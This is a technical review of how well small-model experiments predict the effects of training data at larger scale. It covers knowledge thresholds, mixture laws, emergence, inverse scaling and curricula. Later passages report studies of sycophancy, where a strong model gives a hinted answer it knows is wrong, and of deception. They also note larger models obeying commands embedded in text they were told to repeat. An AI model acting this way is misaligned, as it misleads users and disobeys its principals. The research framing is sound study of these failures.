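The main experiments on model size went up to 410 million parameters and used 320,000 biographies and 32 billion training tokens. With the share of biographies fixed, accuracy stayed near zero up to a certain model size and then rose quickly to above 60 per cent. The same thing happened when the share varied and the model stayed at 70 million parameters:

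| Share of biographies | Accuracy |
|---:|---:|
| 10% | 0.4% |
| 15% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 40.4% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

Guessing would score 0.44 per cent. The scores are averages over three seeds, with standard deviations of about 3 points or less, so noise can't explain the pattern. Most of the other experiments were run only once.

Longer training didn't help below the threshold. At a 20 per cent share, Gu and colleagues trained the 70-million-parameter model for 16 times as long, until each biography had appeared about 3,000 times, and its accuracy was still near zero.

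The model could have stored all the biographies in about a tenth of its capacity, but training used that capacity for web text. The five facts about each person come to about 46 bits, so 320,000 people take about 15 million bits. Gu and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that a language model can store about 2 bits per parameter, which comes to 140 million bits for this model.

A 410-million-parameter model trained with 1.28 million biographies shows how this could mislead a data team. When biographies made up 30 per cent of the training mixture, the model answered questions about them no better than chance, and its average score on five general tests was 2.1 points lower than without any biographies, so the data looked useless and harmful. When the share was 40 per cent, accuracy on the biographies was about 80 per cent.

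Gu and colleagues also found thresholds in the share for models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Those models trained on 2 billion and 1 billion tokens, less than one token per parameter, so the results are weak evidence of what a fully trained model of either size would fail to learn.

### The knapsack argument

Gu and colleagues compare training to packing a knapsack. Someone with limited space takes the items worth the most for the space they fill. The space is the model's capacity, and an item's worth is how much it lowers the test loss, which is the loss on new text drawn from the same mixture.

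Let r be the share of biographies in the training text, and p the frequency of any one fact within the biographies. Storing one more bit about a fact lowers the average loss by r × p. All the facts are equally frequent, so the reduction per bit stays constant until the model has stored them all.

Web text has diminishing returns. If a model that devotes capacity m to it has a web loss of C + A/m^α, one more unit of capacity lowers the average loss by

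$$(1-r)\,\frac{A\alpha}{m^{\alpha+1}}$$

A model with total capacity M minimises its loss by using everything for web text, as long as this value at m = M is greater than r × p. Setting the two equal gives the threshold:

$$M_{\text{thres}} = \left(\frac{(1-r)\,A\alpha}{r\,p}\right)^{1/(\alpha+1)}$$

For a small share, rearranging gives a critical share proportional to 1/(p × M^(α+1)). Larger models can therefore learn from much smaller shares.

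In this invented example, α is 0.5 and the facts need 200 units of capacity in total. At a 20 per cent share, each unit used for facts is worth 0.8, and the next unit used for web text is worth 6,400/m^1.5. These values are equal at m = 400. At a 10 per cent share, the values are 0.4 and 7,200/m^1.5, which are equal at about m = 687.

| Model capacity | Facts learned, 20% share | Facts learned, 10% share |
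|---:|---:|---:|
| 200 | 0% | 0% |
| 400 | 0% | 0% |
| 500 | 50% | 0% |
| 600 | 100% | 0% |
| 800 | 100% | 57% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% |

At a 20 per cent share, a model with 400 units stores none of the facts, although it has twice the capacity needed to hold them all. Each unit beyond 400 goes to facts until the model has stored them all, at 600 units.

To test the power law, Gu and colleagues divided 10,000 biographies into 100 groups that appeared at different frequencies, and found the frequency below which models of each size began to fail. This threshold was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power 1.152. The theory predicts an exponent of α + 1, which they separately estimated to be 1.283 using the web loss. A tenfold larger model can therefore learn facts about 14 times rarer by the measured exponent, or 19 times rarer by the predicted one.

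The threshold depends on how often each fact appears, so removing some facts can help a model learn the rest. With biographies at 20 per cent of the training text, the 410-million-parameter model learned essentially nothing from the full set of 1.28 million. When the researchers kept a random 720,000 and repeated them more often to fill the same share, accuracy on those people was 39.8 per cent. When they kept 800,000, accuracy was only 1.2 per cent. The theory implies that removing biographies should hurt a model large enough to learn all 1.28 million, because it would lose the 560,000 that were removed and gain nothing in return.

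### How common text overwrites rare text

The knapsack argument describes the best outcome training could reach, but it doesn't explain how a model fails to retain something it has seen 3,000 times. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, studied that process in models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 210 billion tokens of the Dolma corpus. They inserted small invented tasks into the text. In one, the model had to compare two tokens by a hidden ordering of 100 tokens. They varied the task's frequency from about 1,000 examples per batch to one every ten batches, and kept half of the 10,000 possible examples for testing.

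Larger models learned much rarer versions of the tasks. They could also answer held-out examples, so they had learned the ordering and not just memorised pairs. Huang and colleagues then kept the total number of examples fixed but changed the spacing. Models did worse when 100 examples arrived together every 100 batches than when one arrived in every batch, so the total was not the only factor that mattered.

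They argue that a small model partly learns the task from each burst, but updates from ordinary text overwrite that learning before the next burst arrives. To test this, they measured how much updates from ordinary text overlapped with the direction that improves the task, in the neurons most involved in it. In the 20-million-parameter model, the overlap averaged 0.10 and varied widely between batches. In the 1-billion-parameter model, it was almost zero, so training on ordinary text barely interfered with the task. Common patterns also produce weaker updates once a larger model has learned them well.

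This fits the failure after 3,000 exposures, since more repetitions don't help if the model forgets each one. But the gradient measurements cover only one task, and Huang and colleagues did not test models above 4 billion parameters or models trained far past the compute-optimal ratio.

### Mixture laws with fixed and moving optima

Real sources are less uniform than a list of biographies. Wikipedia has both famous and obscure facts, each with its own threshold, so Gu and colleagues expect the benefit of such a source to change more gradually. The best mixture can still change as models grow. Whether a small experiment can reveal this depends on the formula used to interpret its results.

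A mixture law is a formula that predicts loss from the data mixture, usually after fitting it to many small runs. In an additive law, the mixture and the scale have separate terms:

$$L(h,N,D) = f(h) + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here h is the mixture, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The difference in loss between two mixtures is f(h₁) − f(h₂), which doesn't depend on N or D, so the difference and the best mixture are the same at every scale. A team that fits this formula has assumed premise 3, and the fitted formula cannot predict a crossover, whatever the results of the team's small runs.

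Li, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, start from the knapsack idea and derive a law in which mixture and size interact:

$$L(h,M) = C + \sum_i \frac{K_i}{w_i^{\alpha_i}\,M^{\beta_i}}$$

M is model size and wᵢ is the weight that the mixture gives to one kind of content. Each kind has its own exponent βᵢ, so some losses fall faster than others as the model grows, and the best mixture moves towards the content whose loss falls more slowly. With two sources that share the same α, the ratio of their best weights is proportional to

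$$M^{(\beta_2-\beta_1)/(1+\alpha)}$$

Suppose α is 0.25, the β exponents differ by 0.1, and an even split is best for the proxy. A model 10 times larger would do best with a 55:45 split, and one 1,000 times larger with 63:37. A shift like this is easy to miss between models of similar size but can matter when the sizes are far apart.

Li, Gu and Zhang fitted their law to sparse models with up to 7 billion parameters, of which 150 million are active for each token. They varied the mixture only in the last 20 billion tokens of training. For a balanced set of goals, the law's best mixture has a larger share of textbooks and other knowledge data as models grow, and smaller shares of mathematics and code. These shares come from the formula, not from a separate search at each size.

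They did test the law's recommended mixture on a model with 55 billion parameters, 1.2 billion of them active. The model's weighted average score was 53.2 per cent with that mixture, compared with 51.4 with a mixture chosen on small models without regard to size and 52.6 with the closest rival law's mixture. It also scored higher than with the size-blind mixture on all seven tests, but the two methods differ in other ways, so accounting for size may not explain the whole gain.

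The best mixture can also change with training length. In *AutoScale*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained a 774-million-parameter model on mixtures optimised for 0.3 billion and 1.2 billion tokens. Each mixture performed best at the length it was made for. Mixtures from *RegMix*, which does not adjust for training length, fell further behind in the longer runs.

Kang and colleagues also prove that if each source lowers the loss by its own power law, the best token counts at two budgets determine the best counts at any larger one. In an exaggerated example, suppose the best amounts are 50 million tokens each of Wikipedia and web text at the first budget, then 100 million and 200 million at the second. Wikipedia doubled and web text quadrupled, so applying the same factors again gives 200 million and 800 million. Wikipedia's share falls from 50 to 33 to 20 per cent across the three budgets.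 In their experiments, sources such as Wikipedia and scientific papers helped most in short runs, while varied web text kept lowering the loss in longer ones.

This seems to conflict with Li, Gu and Zhang's finding that knowledge data should get a growing share, but the two experiments scaled different things. Kang and colleagues trained a model of fixed size for longer, so it got closer to exhausting what a narrow source could teach. Li, Gu and Zhang made the model larger, which gave it more capacity for facts. A frontier run is both larger and longer than its proxies, so neither experiment alone shows which way its best mixture will move.

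Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, put both effects into one formula. For source i, with share hᵢ,

$$L_i \approx c_i\,x_i^{-b_i} + A_i\,(D h_i)^{-a_i} + E_i$$

The first term is the loss from skills the model has no capacity for, where xᵢ is the capacity the source gets in competition with the others. The second is the error from seeing too few examples of the skills the model does learn.

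Competition for capacity alone would not change the best mixture. If only the first term depended on the mixture, a team that wanted the lowest weighted average loss over several sources should train on those same weights at every model size, because training would already divide the capacity in the best way for that goal. The second term shifts the best mixture towards sources that are harder to learn. A model that ignores the biographies is therefore using its capacity well for its training mixture, but this becomes a problem when developers value the facts more than their share of the training text implies.

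Dai and Zheng fitted their formula to models with 200 million parameters and used it to choose a mixture for models with 700 million. That mixture gave a lower loss than both the one that was best at 200 million and the one chosen by an additive law. In a second test, they extrapolated from 122 million parameters to 1 billion. The extrapolated mixture again beat the one that was best at the smaller size, but it only tied with the additive law's mixture. The additive law had an advantage in this test because its fit included results from 1-billion-parameter models. A fixed optimum may therefore be good enough when the experiments are close to the target's size.

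### Whether several small sizes are enough

These results suggest that small experiments can still be useful. If the best mixture changes predictably with model size, a team can measure the change in several small models and extrapolate, which takes much less compute than a full-scale search. Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*, did this by combining scaling laws for training steps and model size with a law for mixtures. Their chosen mixture for a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens performed about as well as the default mixture would with 48 per cent more training. Li, Gu and Zhang found their best mixtures using less compute than one full run of the target model. Their predictions were most accurate when they concentrated their experiments on the smallest and largest model sizes within their compute budget.

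Extrapolation can still go wrong when the trend is real. In *Data Mixture Optimization*, Yen and colleagues (2025) argue that a single predicted curve relies on strong assumptions, and they propose a method that tracks the uncertainty instead. They tested it with a simulator built from 472 training runs, on models from 20 million to 1 billion parameters, so they did not test it across a gap like the one between public proxies and frontier models.

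The power law for biographies is also less exact than its two similar exponents suggest. At 70 million parameters, learning 320,000 biographies required a share of 25 to 30 per cent. Extrapolating from that result, a 410-million-parameter model with a 20 per cent share should learn 1.4 to 2.3 million, but the observed limit was between 720,000 and 800,000. The larger model had fewer training tokens per parameter, which may explain some of the gap, but training it four times as long on the full 1.28 million did not help.

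A threshold above every tested size is a more serious problem, because then there is no trend to extend. In the invented example with a 20 per cent share, proxies with 200, 300 and 400 units of capacity would all learn nothing. Any ordinary curve fitted to those results would predict that a model with 600 units also learns nothing, when it learns everything. Measuring loss instead of accuracy wouldn't solve this, since Gu and colleagues found the same thresholds in validation loss.

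The capacity-aware law would not reveal such a threshold either. Its derivation assumes that every kind of content gets some capacity, and Li, Gu and Zhang raised or lowered each source's share by only a fifth. A law fitted to modest changes around a working mixture can describe gradual shifts in the best mixture, but not a benefit that appears suddenly.

A team that suspects a threshold can raise the rare source's share of its small models' training data until they start to learn it. Repeating this at several sizes shows how the critical share falls as models grow, and the team can extrapolate that trend instead of scores that are all zero. The forecast would be rough, but it could still show whether the planned share is far above the threshold, far below it or too close to tell. Over a thousandfold increase in size, the difference between exponents of 1.15 and 1.28 changes the predicted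 share by a factor of about 2.5, and the forecast for 410 million parameters was off by about that much over a sixfold increase.

A small model's failure to learn is much weaker evidence against a collection of separate rare facts than against documents that all teach one lesson. In another of Gu and colleagues' experiments, a 70-million-parameter model learned to find the largest of 30 numbers with 60 per cent accuracy when examples made up only about 0.01 per cent of its training text. The biographies needed a share thousands of times larger. Every number example teaches the same procedure, while each biography contains facts that appear in no other.

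## Inverse scaling and emergence

Small models lack many abilities besides the recall of rare facts, and on a few tasks they do better than large ones. Emergence means that an ability is absent from smaller models and present in larger ones. Inverse scaling means that performance on a task gets worse as models grow. Both terms describe how results change with size under a single data recipe, whereas a reversal concerns the difference between two recipes. These invented accuracies show how the patterns can combine:

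| What happens as models grow | Recipe A, small → large | Recipe B, small → large | A's lead, small → large |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Both get worse | 70% → 50% | 60% → 40% | +10 → +10 |
| Only A gets worse | 70% → 50% | 60% → 60% | +10 → −10 |
| Both improve, B faster | 60% → 70% | 55% → 80% | +5 → −10 |
| An ability appears with both | 25% → 60% | 25% → 60% | 0 → 0 |
| An ability appears only with B | 27% → 27% | 25% → 60% | +2 → −33 |

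Under inverse scaling, recipe A stays ahead in the first row of the table, but B overtakes it in the second. In the third row, the ranking reverses even though both recipes improve. Each reversal meets Wang and Kanamori's condition because the two recipes' changes differ by more than the original lead.

Instruction tuning, or fine-tuning a model on tasks written as instructions, is a real case much like the last row. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) reports that it made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unseen tasks. It helped only at about 10²³ operations, or 68 to 100 billion parameters, far more than the models in most public comparisons have. But the crossover doesn't depend on size alone, since another team soon got the benefit in smaller models with a different architecture.

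### Tasks on which larger models did worse

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest to find tasks of this kind. It drew 99 submissions, and 11 won prizes. The test models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and others. They had 13 million to 280 billion parameters and took roughly 10¹⁸ to 10²³ operations to train.

One winning task, Memo Trap, asks for a quote that ends in "heavy" and supplies the opening words "Absence makes the heart grow". A model passes if it gives "heavy" a higher probability than "fonder". In most model families, accuracy fell steadily with size as models more often favored the familiar ending. Another task, NeQA, adds "not" to multiple-choice questions, so a model has to choose whether "dog" or "pigeon" is what a beagle is not. Small models scored about as well as random guessing. Beyond about 10²² operations, many families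 scored worse than that, apparently because they had learned that a beagle is a dog but failed to account for the "not".

McKenzie and colleagues propose four causes of inverse scaling. A model may repeat memorised text instead of following its instructions, as in Memo Trap, or copy bad patterns from its training data, such as common errors in logic. A task may contain an easier task that the model does instead, as in NeQA. Correct examples in the prompt may also suggest a wrong rule. Memorised text and copied errors come directly from the training data, so different data might change those trends. The contest couldn't test this, because it compared existing models.

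Several of the trends reversed in larger models. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the same tasks on Google's PaLM models, which had 1 to 540 billion parameters. The largest took about five times as much compute to train as any model in the contest. As model size increased, accuracy fell and then rose again on six of the 11 tasks (U-shaped scaling), kept falling on four, and improved throughout on one. The researchers guess that medium-sized models do the easier task and only the largest can ignore it. Adding a single worked example to the prompt turned the four remaining declines into U-shaped or flat curves, so the trend also depends on the prompt.

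Performance that follows a U-shaped curve can still end below where it started. On Memo Trap and NeQA, the largest PaLM model did worse than the smallest, and GPT-4 did worse on Memo Trap than every GPT-3 model. Performance can also improve with scale and then decline. In another of the contest's tasks, models had to repeat or capitalise sentences and ignore any commands inside them. They improved up to about 10²¹ operations and then got worse, as larger models began to follow the commands. A safety team that tested only models below that level would have expected scale to solve the problem.

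### Sudden abilities and the scoring objection

Wei, Tay and colleagues list dozens of abilities that researchers had seen only in large models. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems until they reached 13 billion parameters. On the MMLU exam questions, models from three families did no better than guessing at about 10 billion parameters, but far better at 70 to 280 billion.

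Researchers can easily misjudge why a model fails a task when it is too small for the ability to have emerged. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, failed a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause. PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later passed the test without the major changes they had suggested.

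According to Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, many apparent jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. If an answer has L tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of a fully correct answer is p^L. For ten tokens:

| Chance of getting each token right | Average wrong tokens | Chance that all ten are right |
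|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.1% |
| 0.65 | 3.5 | 1.3% |
| 0.80 | 2.0 | 10.7% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 59.9% |

Per-token accuracy rises by 0.15 from each row to the next, but the final step raises the chance of a perfect answer from about 11 to 60 per cent. On a test of 100 questions, the model in the first row would probably score zero and appear to lack the ability.

Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed this with GPT-3 models on two arithmetic tasks. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the jumps became gradual improvements. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. They also found that over 92 per cent of the claimed cases of emergence in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, relied on one of two all-or-nothing scores. They argue that these cases don't establish that language models have emergent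 abilities, but they don't rule out such abilities.

The same arithmetic can hide the effect of a data intervention. If one recipe gives a small model a per-token accuracy of 0.50 and another gives 0.52, the chances of a perfect ten-token answer are 0.10 and 0.14 per cent. A team would need about 44,000 questions per recipe to tell them apart by two standard errors. If it counted correct tokens instead, it would need about 500. This probably helps explain why, on coding tests in DataDecide, the probability of the right answer was much more useful than accuracy.

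### Predicting an ability before it appears

Better scoring doesn't remove every jump in performance. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a model cannot solve without a minimum number of layers. The most useful evidence on ordinary tests comes from *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). Du, Zeng and colleagues trained models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on one corpus, and found that models with the same pretraining loss did about equally well, whatever their size. On eight of 12 tests, scores improved steadily as loss fell. On the other four, a mix of exam questions and mathematics problems in English and Chinese, scores stayed near chance until loss fell to about 2.2. For the exam questions, this threshold remained when the team scored models by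 the probability of the correct choice.

If loss matters more than size, a team could train a small proxy for longer until the ability appears. But this works only up to a point. Loss above its floor is roughly A/N^α + B/D^β, for N parameters and D tokens. As Huang and colleagues point out, unlimited data removes only the second term. At the compute-optimal ratio, that term is α/β times the first, so a small model with unlimited data can match a compute-optimal large one only if

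$$N_{\text{small}} > \frac{N_{\text{large}}}{(1+\alpha/\beta)^{1/\alpha}}$$

With Huang and colleagues' exponents of 0.46 and 0.51, the small model needs about a quarter as many parameters as the large one. Other fitted exponents would give a different fraction, but longer training is unlikely to close a gap of several hundredfold.

Du and colleagues also kept the corpus fixed, whereas a data intervention changes it. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed models trained on two corpora, C4 and RedPajama. On CoQA, a question-answering test, RedPajama looked better when they plotted accuracy against loss on C4 text, but C4 looked better when they used loss on programming code. A team that compares two data recipes at equal loss can therefore get opposite answers depending on which of two reasonable validation texts it uses.

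Lourie and colleagues also found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of 46 tests (39 per cent). A well-designed experiment might find it on more tests, since some of the irregularity came from the set-up. DataDecide's models showed no trend on BoolQ, for example, but the trend was clearer in another set of models with a wider range of losses.

Fine-tuning offers another way to look ahead. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, took models that could only guess on a test and fine-tuned them on different numbers of examples. Fine-tuning made the ability appear at a higher pretraining loss, so weaker models could show it, and more examples moved the threshold further. The team fitted this shift with

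$$E(D) = k\,(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$$

where D is now the number of fine-tuning examples, E is the pretraining loss at which the ability appears, and k, α and C are fitted constants. They then extrapolated down to the few examples that fit in a prompt, to predict when a model would have the ability without fine-tuning.

Using only 3-billion-parameter models, they predicted the threshold accurately on four tests and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The forecasts extended to models trained with about four times as much compute on two tests and twice as much on the other two. This is an advance, but it falls well short of the 44-fold gap in DataDecide, and frontier models are much further away.

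Snell and colleagues also used the method to compare training corpora. They tested two series of OpenLLaMA models that differed only in their training corpus. At 3 billion parameters, neither series scored above chance on MMLU, but the method correctly predicted that the ability would appear first in the series trained on the second corpus. The test covered only one pair of corpora and used loss on C4, so Lourie and colleagues' warning about validation text applies. Still, it shows that a team can sometimes learn how data will affect an ability before ordinary testing detects it.

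Chance can also determine whether an ability appears. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) varied the data and the model size, with 80 runs per setting. They reset the top layer of a pretrained model, then trained it on news text mixed with MMLU questions. At 500 million parameters and 5 per cent MMLU questions, most runs scored near zero because the models didn't answer in the required format. At 10 per cent, the runs split into two groups, one scoring near zero and one at or above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Above 20 per cent, every run scored at about the guessing level or higher. A 1.5-billion-parameter model reached that level reliably with 10 per cent MMLU questions. The larger model was also trained for five passes over the data instead of two, so its size may not be the only reason.

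The split at 10 per cent remained when Zhao and colleagues measured loss instead of accuracy, so it wasn't a scoring artefact. Such a split is a serious problem for experiments with one run per recipe. Suppose an ability appears in 30 per cent of runs with recipe A and 60 per cent with recipe B. With one run of each, a team would see B ahead 42 per cent of the time, A ahead 12 per cent and no clear difference 46 per cent, so it would miss B's large advantage more often than not.

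### Unwanted behaviours and model size

Safety researchers often care about abilities and habits they don't want a model to have, and some of these increase with model size. McKenzie and colleagues cite earlier work in which larger models memorised more of their training data and the largest GPT-3 models wrote more toxic text.

The evidence on sycophancy, or deferring to a user who is wrong, is mixed. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), larger models gave up correct answers less often, although models of every size were susceptible. In *How Scaling VLMs Trades Cognitive Biases* (2025), which tested models that take images and text, total sycophancy mostly increased with size. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) reports lower deception scores in larger open models, but size accounted for only about a third of the variation. These results provide no general rule for extrapolating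 from a small model.

A score of zero is especially easy to misread. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) reports a test in which models attempted hard mathematics problems that came with a wrong hint. GPT-3.5 adopted the hint on none of 100 problems, while the much stronger GPT-5.1 adopted it on eight. But GPT-3.5 was sycophantic 24 to 32 per cent of the time on easier problems, so its zero on the hard ones was not evidence that it resists sycophancy in general.

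*Internal Reasoning vs. External Control* (2026) attributes the zero to a lack of skill, arguing that a model needs considerable ability to justify a wrong answer. But in the eight failures, the stronger model worked out the right answer, noted that the hint was wrong, and gave the hint's value anyway. That looks more like obedience than rationalisation. The two models also differ in much more than size.

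A behaviour can also be absent because of a model's training stage. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) covers 13 versions of models from five families. Every base model (one with no post-training) deferred to claims in the prompt. But base models rarely dropped an earlier answer when the user objected, while every post-trained model did so. A proxy that stops after pretraining could therefore miss the tendency to give in to objections, whatever its size.

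These results compare existing models, so they don't measure how a data intervention changes the behaviour. But they show how premise 4, that the measure stands for what the team wants, can fail. Suppose a team removes certain documents to make models less deceptive, and its small models never deceive, whether or not they were trained on those documents. The measured effect is zero, but the deception rate was already zero and could not fall. In a model that can deceive, the intervention might work well, do nothing or backfire.

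A smoother measure helps if the small model has begun to develop the behaviour. For example, the probability it gives to a deceptive reply might differ between the two datasets before the model ever gives such a reply. But if deception in the target model depends on planning that the small model can't do, that probability may reflect little more than how familiar the wording is, and more precise scoring won't show how the data affect deception.

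The team could try to bring out the behaviour by fine-tuning, as Snell and colleagues did with exam questions. Snell and colleagues warn that this may work less well when a task combines many skills, as agents' tasks often do. Fine-tuning a model to deceive could also outweigh the effect of the documents the team removed. For such behaviours, the team needs a model already capable of them.

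## Training order and the timing of safety data

Two models trained on the same documents can turn out differently if the documents come in a different order. Developers usually shuffle the documents, but they can also order them deliberately. Curriculum learning traditionally puts easy examples before hard ones. A related approach starts with ordinary text and ends with the highest-quality text, and midtraining is a coarse version of this. Developers can also choose when to introduce a special source, such as mathematics or documents meant to make the model safer.

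### Why order can matter

Two opposing effects make position important. The learning rate usually falls during training, so late text produces smaller corrections. But later corrections partly overwrite earlier ones, so late text is also fresher. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, describe both effects with one formula. Most language models train with AdamW, an algorithm that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step and then adds the new correction. The correction from step i therefore has this weight in the final parameters:

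$$c_i = \eta_i\lambda\prod_{j=i+1}^{T}(1-\eta_j\lambda)$$

Here η is the learning rate, λ the weight decay and T the number of steps. The product is the part of the correction that survives all later shrinking. In this worked example, a correction shrinks to 37 per cent of its size over a tenth of the run when the learning rate is at its peak:

| Part of training | Weight at a constant learning rate | Weight with linear decay to zero |
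|---|---:|---:|
| First fifth | under 1% | 3% |
| Second fifth | under 1% | 12% |
| Third fifth | 2% | 28% |
| Fourth fifth | 12% | 37% |
| Last fifth | 86% | 18% |

At a constant learning rate, the best text should come last. If the learning rate decays linearly, text in the last fifth of training has only half the weight of text in the fifth before it. In practice, the best position is somewhat later than the formula suggests, because an early correction also becomes less useful as the rest of the model changes.

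*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) shows that changing the learning rate schedule can reverse which data order works best. The researchers took a 630-million-parameter model trained on 200 billion tokens of web text and trained it on another 21 billion tokens, including a fixed amount of mathematics. Introducing the mathematics early and mixing it with web text gave lower loss on mathematics when the learning rate fell throughout this second stage, but saving all the mathematics for the end was better when the learning rate stayed constant. The same reversal occurred in a sparse model with 3 billion parameters. In all 19 tests of when to start lowering the learning rate, it was best to keep the rate high after the mathematics was introduced and lower it only near the end.

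*Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a much smaller model, with 100 million parameters and a trillion training tokens. Using more curated text in the last tenth of the run helped when the learning rate stayed high until then, but slightly hurt when the rate had been falling gradually throughout. A finding about order can therefore fail premise 2, that incidental settings don't decide the winner, even when model size doesn't change.

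Order may also matter less in large models. Huang and colleagues found that ordinary text overwrote a rare task much less in a 1-billion-parameter model than in one with 20 million, so a large model should keep more of what it learned early and depend less on what came last. However, Bergsma and colleagues measured how well finished models retained text from each point in training, and the curves had nearly the same shape at 111 million and 3.3 billion parameters. They had matched the number of tokens per parameter and how quickly old weight updates decayed relative to the length of the run. If that holds for larger models, the best position for good text may not depend much on size once these settings match.

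### Linguistic curricula in Pythia models

Elgaar and Amiri (2026) ran the most direct test of training order across model sizes in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining: An Analysis of Learning Dynamics*. They trained Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters on 300 billion tokens in four different orders. One order was random. The other three sorted the text from low to high by the age at which people typically learn its words, by how common the words are, or by the variety of its verbs. At 1 billion parameters, their budget covered only the random and verb orders. Every run used the same text.

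They tracked two signs of instability. The first is the gradient noise scale,

$$\mathcal{B} = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}{\lVert G\rVert^2}$$

where G is the average gradient and tr(Σ) is the total variance of the gradients around it. A high value means that different batches of text push the parameters in very different directions. The second concerns the output layer, which turns the model's internal state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. In a small model, this layer has too few independent directions to do the job well, and late in training a few of them can come to dominate. A measure called singular entropy rises when this happens.

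Random order tended to produce noisier gradients in models of 14 to 70 million parameters. In models of up to 160 million, it also tended to produce a sharp late rise in singular entropy, which the three sorted orders did not produce. These gaps had mostly closed by 410 million parameters and were also small at 1 billion.

Accuracy followed a similar pattern on one grammar test, which concerns questions such as "what did she buy?":

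| Model size | Tokens per parameter | Random order | Verb order | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 14 million | 21,000 | 42.4% | 54.6% | +12.2 |
| 31 million | 9,700 | 55.5% | 74.2% | +18.7 |
| 70 million | 4,300 | 63.9% | 77.5% | +13.6 |
| 160 million | 1,900 | 75.0% | 76.2% | +1.2 |
| 410 million | 730 | 83.7% | 82.2% | −1.5 |

The effect fades, but the −1.5 is not good evidence that it reverses, because Elgaar and Amiri repeated runs with new seeds only at the two smallest sizes. Sorting text this way also didn't make small models better in general. This test is one of the most favourable to the verb order. On another test, about phrases like "at most" and "more than", the verb order was 30.5 points worse than random at 14 million parameters and 1.0 point better at 410 million.

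Size may not be the only cause of the fading. Every model trained on 300 billion tokens, so the smallest had about 29 times as many tokens per parameter as the 410-million-parameter model. The instability appeared only late in these very long runs, and after 10 to 60 billion tokens the training orders gave much the same results. A larger model might become unstable too if it trained for long enough, but few developers would train a large model on thousands of tokens per parameter.

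Sorting also affected when each source appeared in training. Ordering by word frequency, for example, put much of the code early and much of the general web text late. The text with the highest verb scores included vocabulary lists. Elgaar and Amiri therefore don't attribute the effects to difficulty alone.

### Curricula that improved larger models

*Beyond Random Sampling* (Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) reports more encouraging results. Its main models had 500 million parameters and trained on 10 billion tokens, ordered by one of six measures of difficulty. The better curricula reached the accuracy of a shuffled run in 18 to 45 per cent fewer steps. The gains lasted longest when the ordered text was used as a warm-up before shuffled text.

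Sorting the warm-up text by the diversity of its vocabulary gave a gain of 3.5 per cent at 500 million parameters, 2.1 per cent at 1 billion and 2.0 per cent at 3 billion. The first and last figures aren't directly comparable, because the 500-million model continued from the best point in the warm-up and the 3-billion model continued from the end. Continuing from the end at 500 million parameters gave 2.6 per cent. With a warm-up ordered by readability, the gain grew from 1.5 per cent at 500 million parameters to 3.2 per cent at 1 billion. The amount of training also varied, so these results show that gains can persist up to 3 billion parameters but don't establish a trend.

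All of these runs used a constant learning rate, which favours curricula. *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares 1.5-billion-parameter models trained on 30 billion tokens, either shuffled or sorted from lowest to highest quality. Sorting gave a clearly lower validation loss at a constant learning rate, but most of the advantage disappeared when the learning rate decayed as usual. With one standard decay schedule, models trained on sorted text averaged 50.3 per cent on eight benchmarks, compared with 50.6 per cent for shuffled text.

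Luo and colleagues then kept the learning rate constant and averaged the parameters from the last six saved versions of the model. Averaging reduces noise, as decay does, but still lets late text change the parameters at the full learning rate. The model trained on sorted text now scored 51.0 per cent, and the one trained on shuffled text scored 49.9. Combining averaging with a mild decay raised the gain over ordinary training to about 1.6 points. The learning rate may therefore partly explain earlier negative results on curricula.

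Luo and colleagues also tried a method from smaller studies, which divides the text into stages and sorts it within each one. Under a cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate gradually throughout the run, this did worse than shuffling at 1.5 billion parameters. The learning rate and the quality score also differed from those in the smaller studies, so the result can't be attributed to scale alone.

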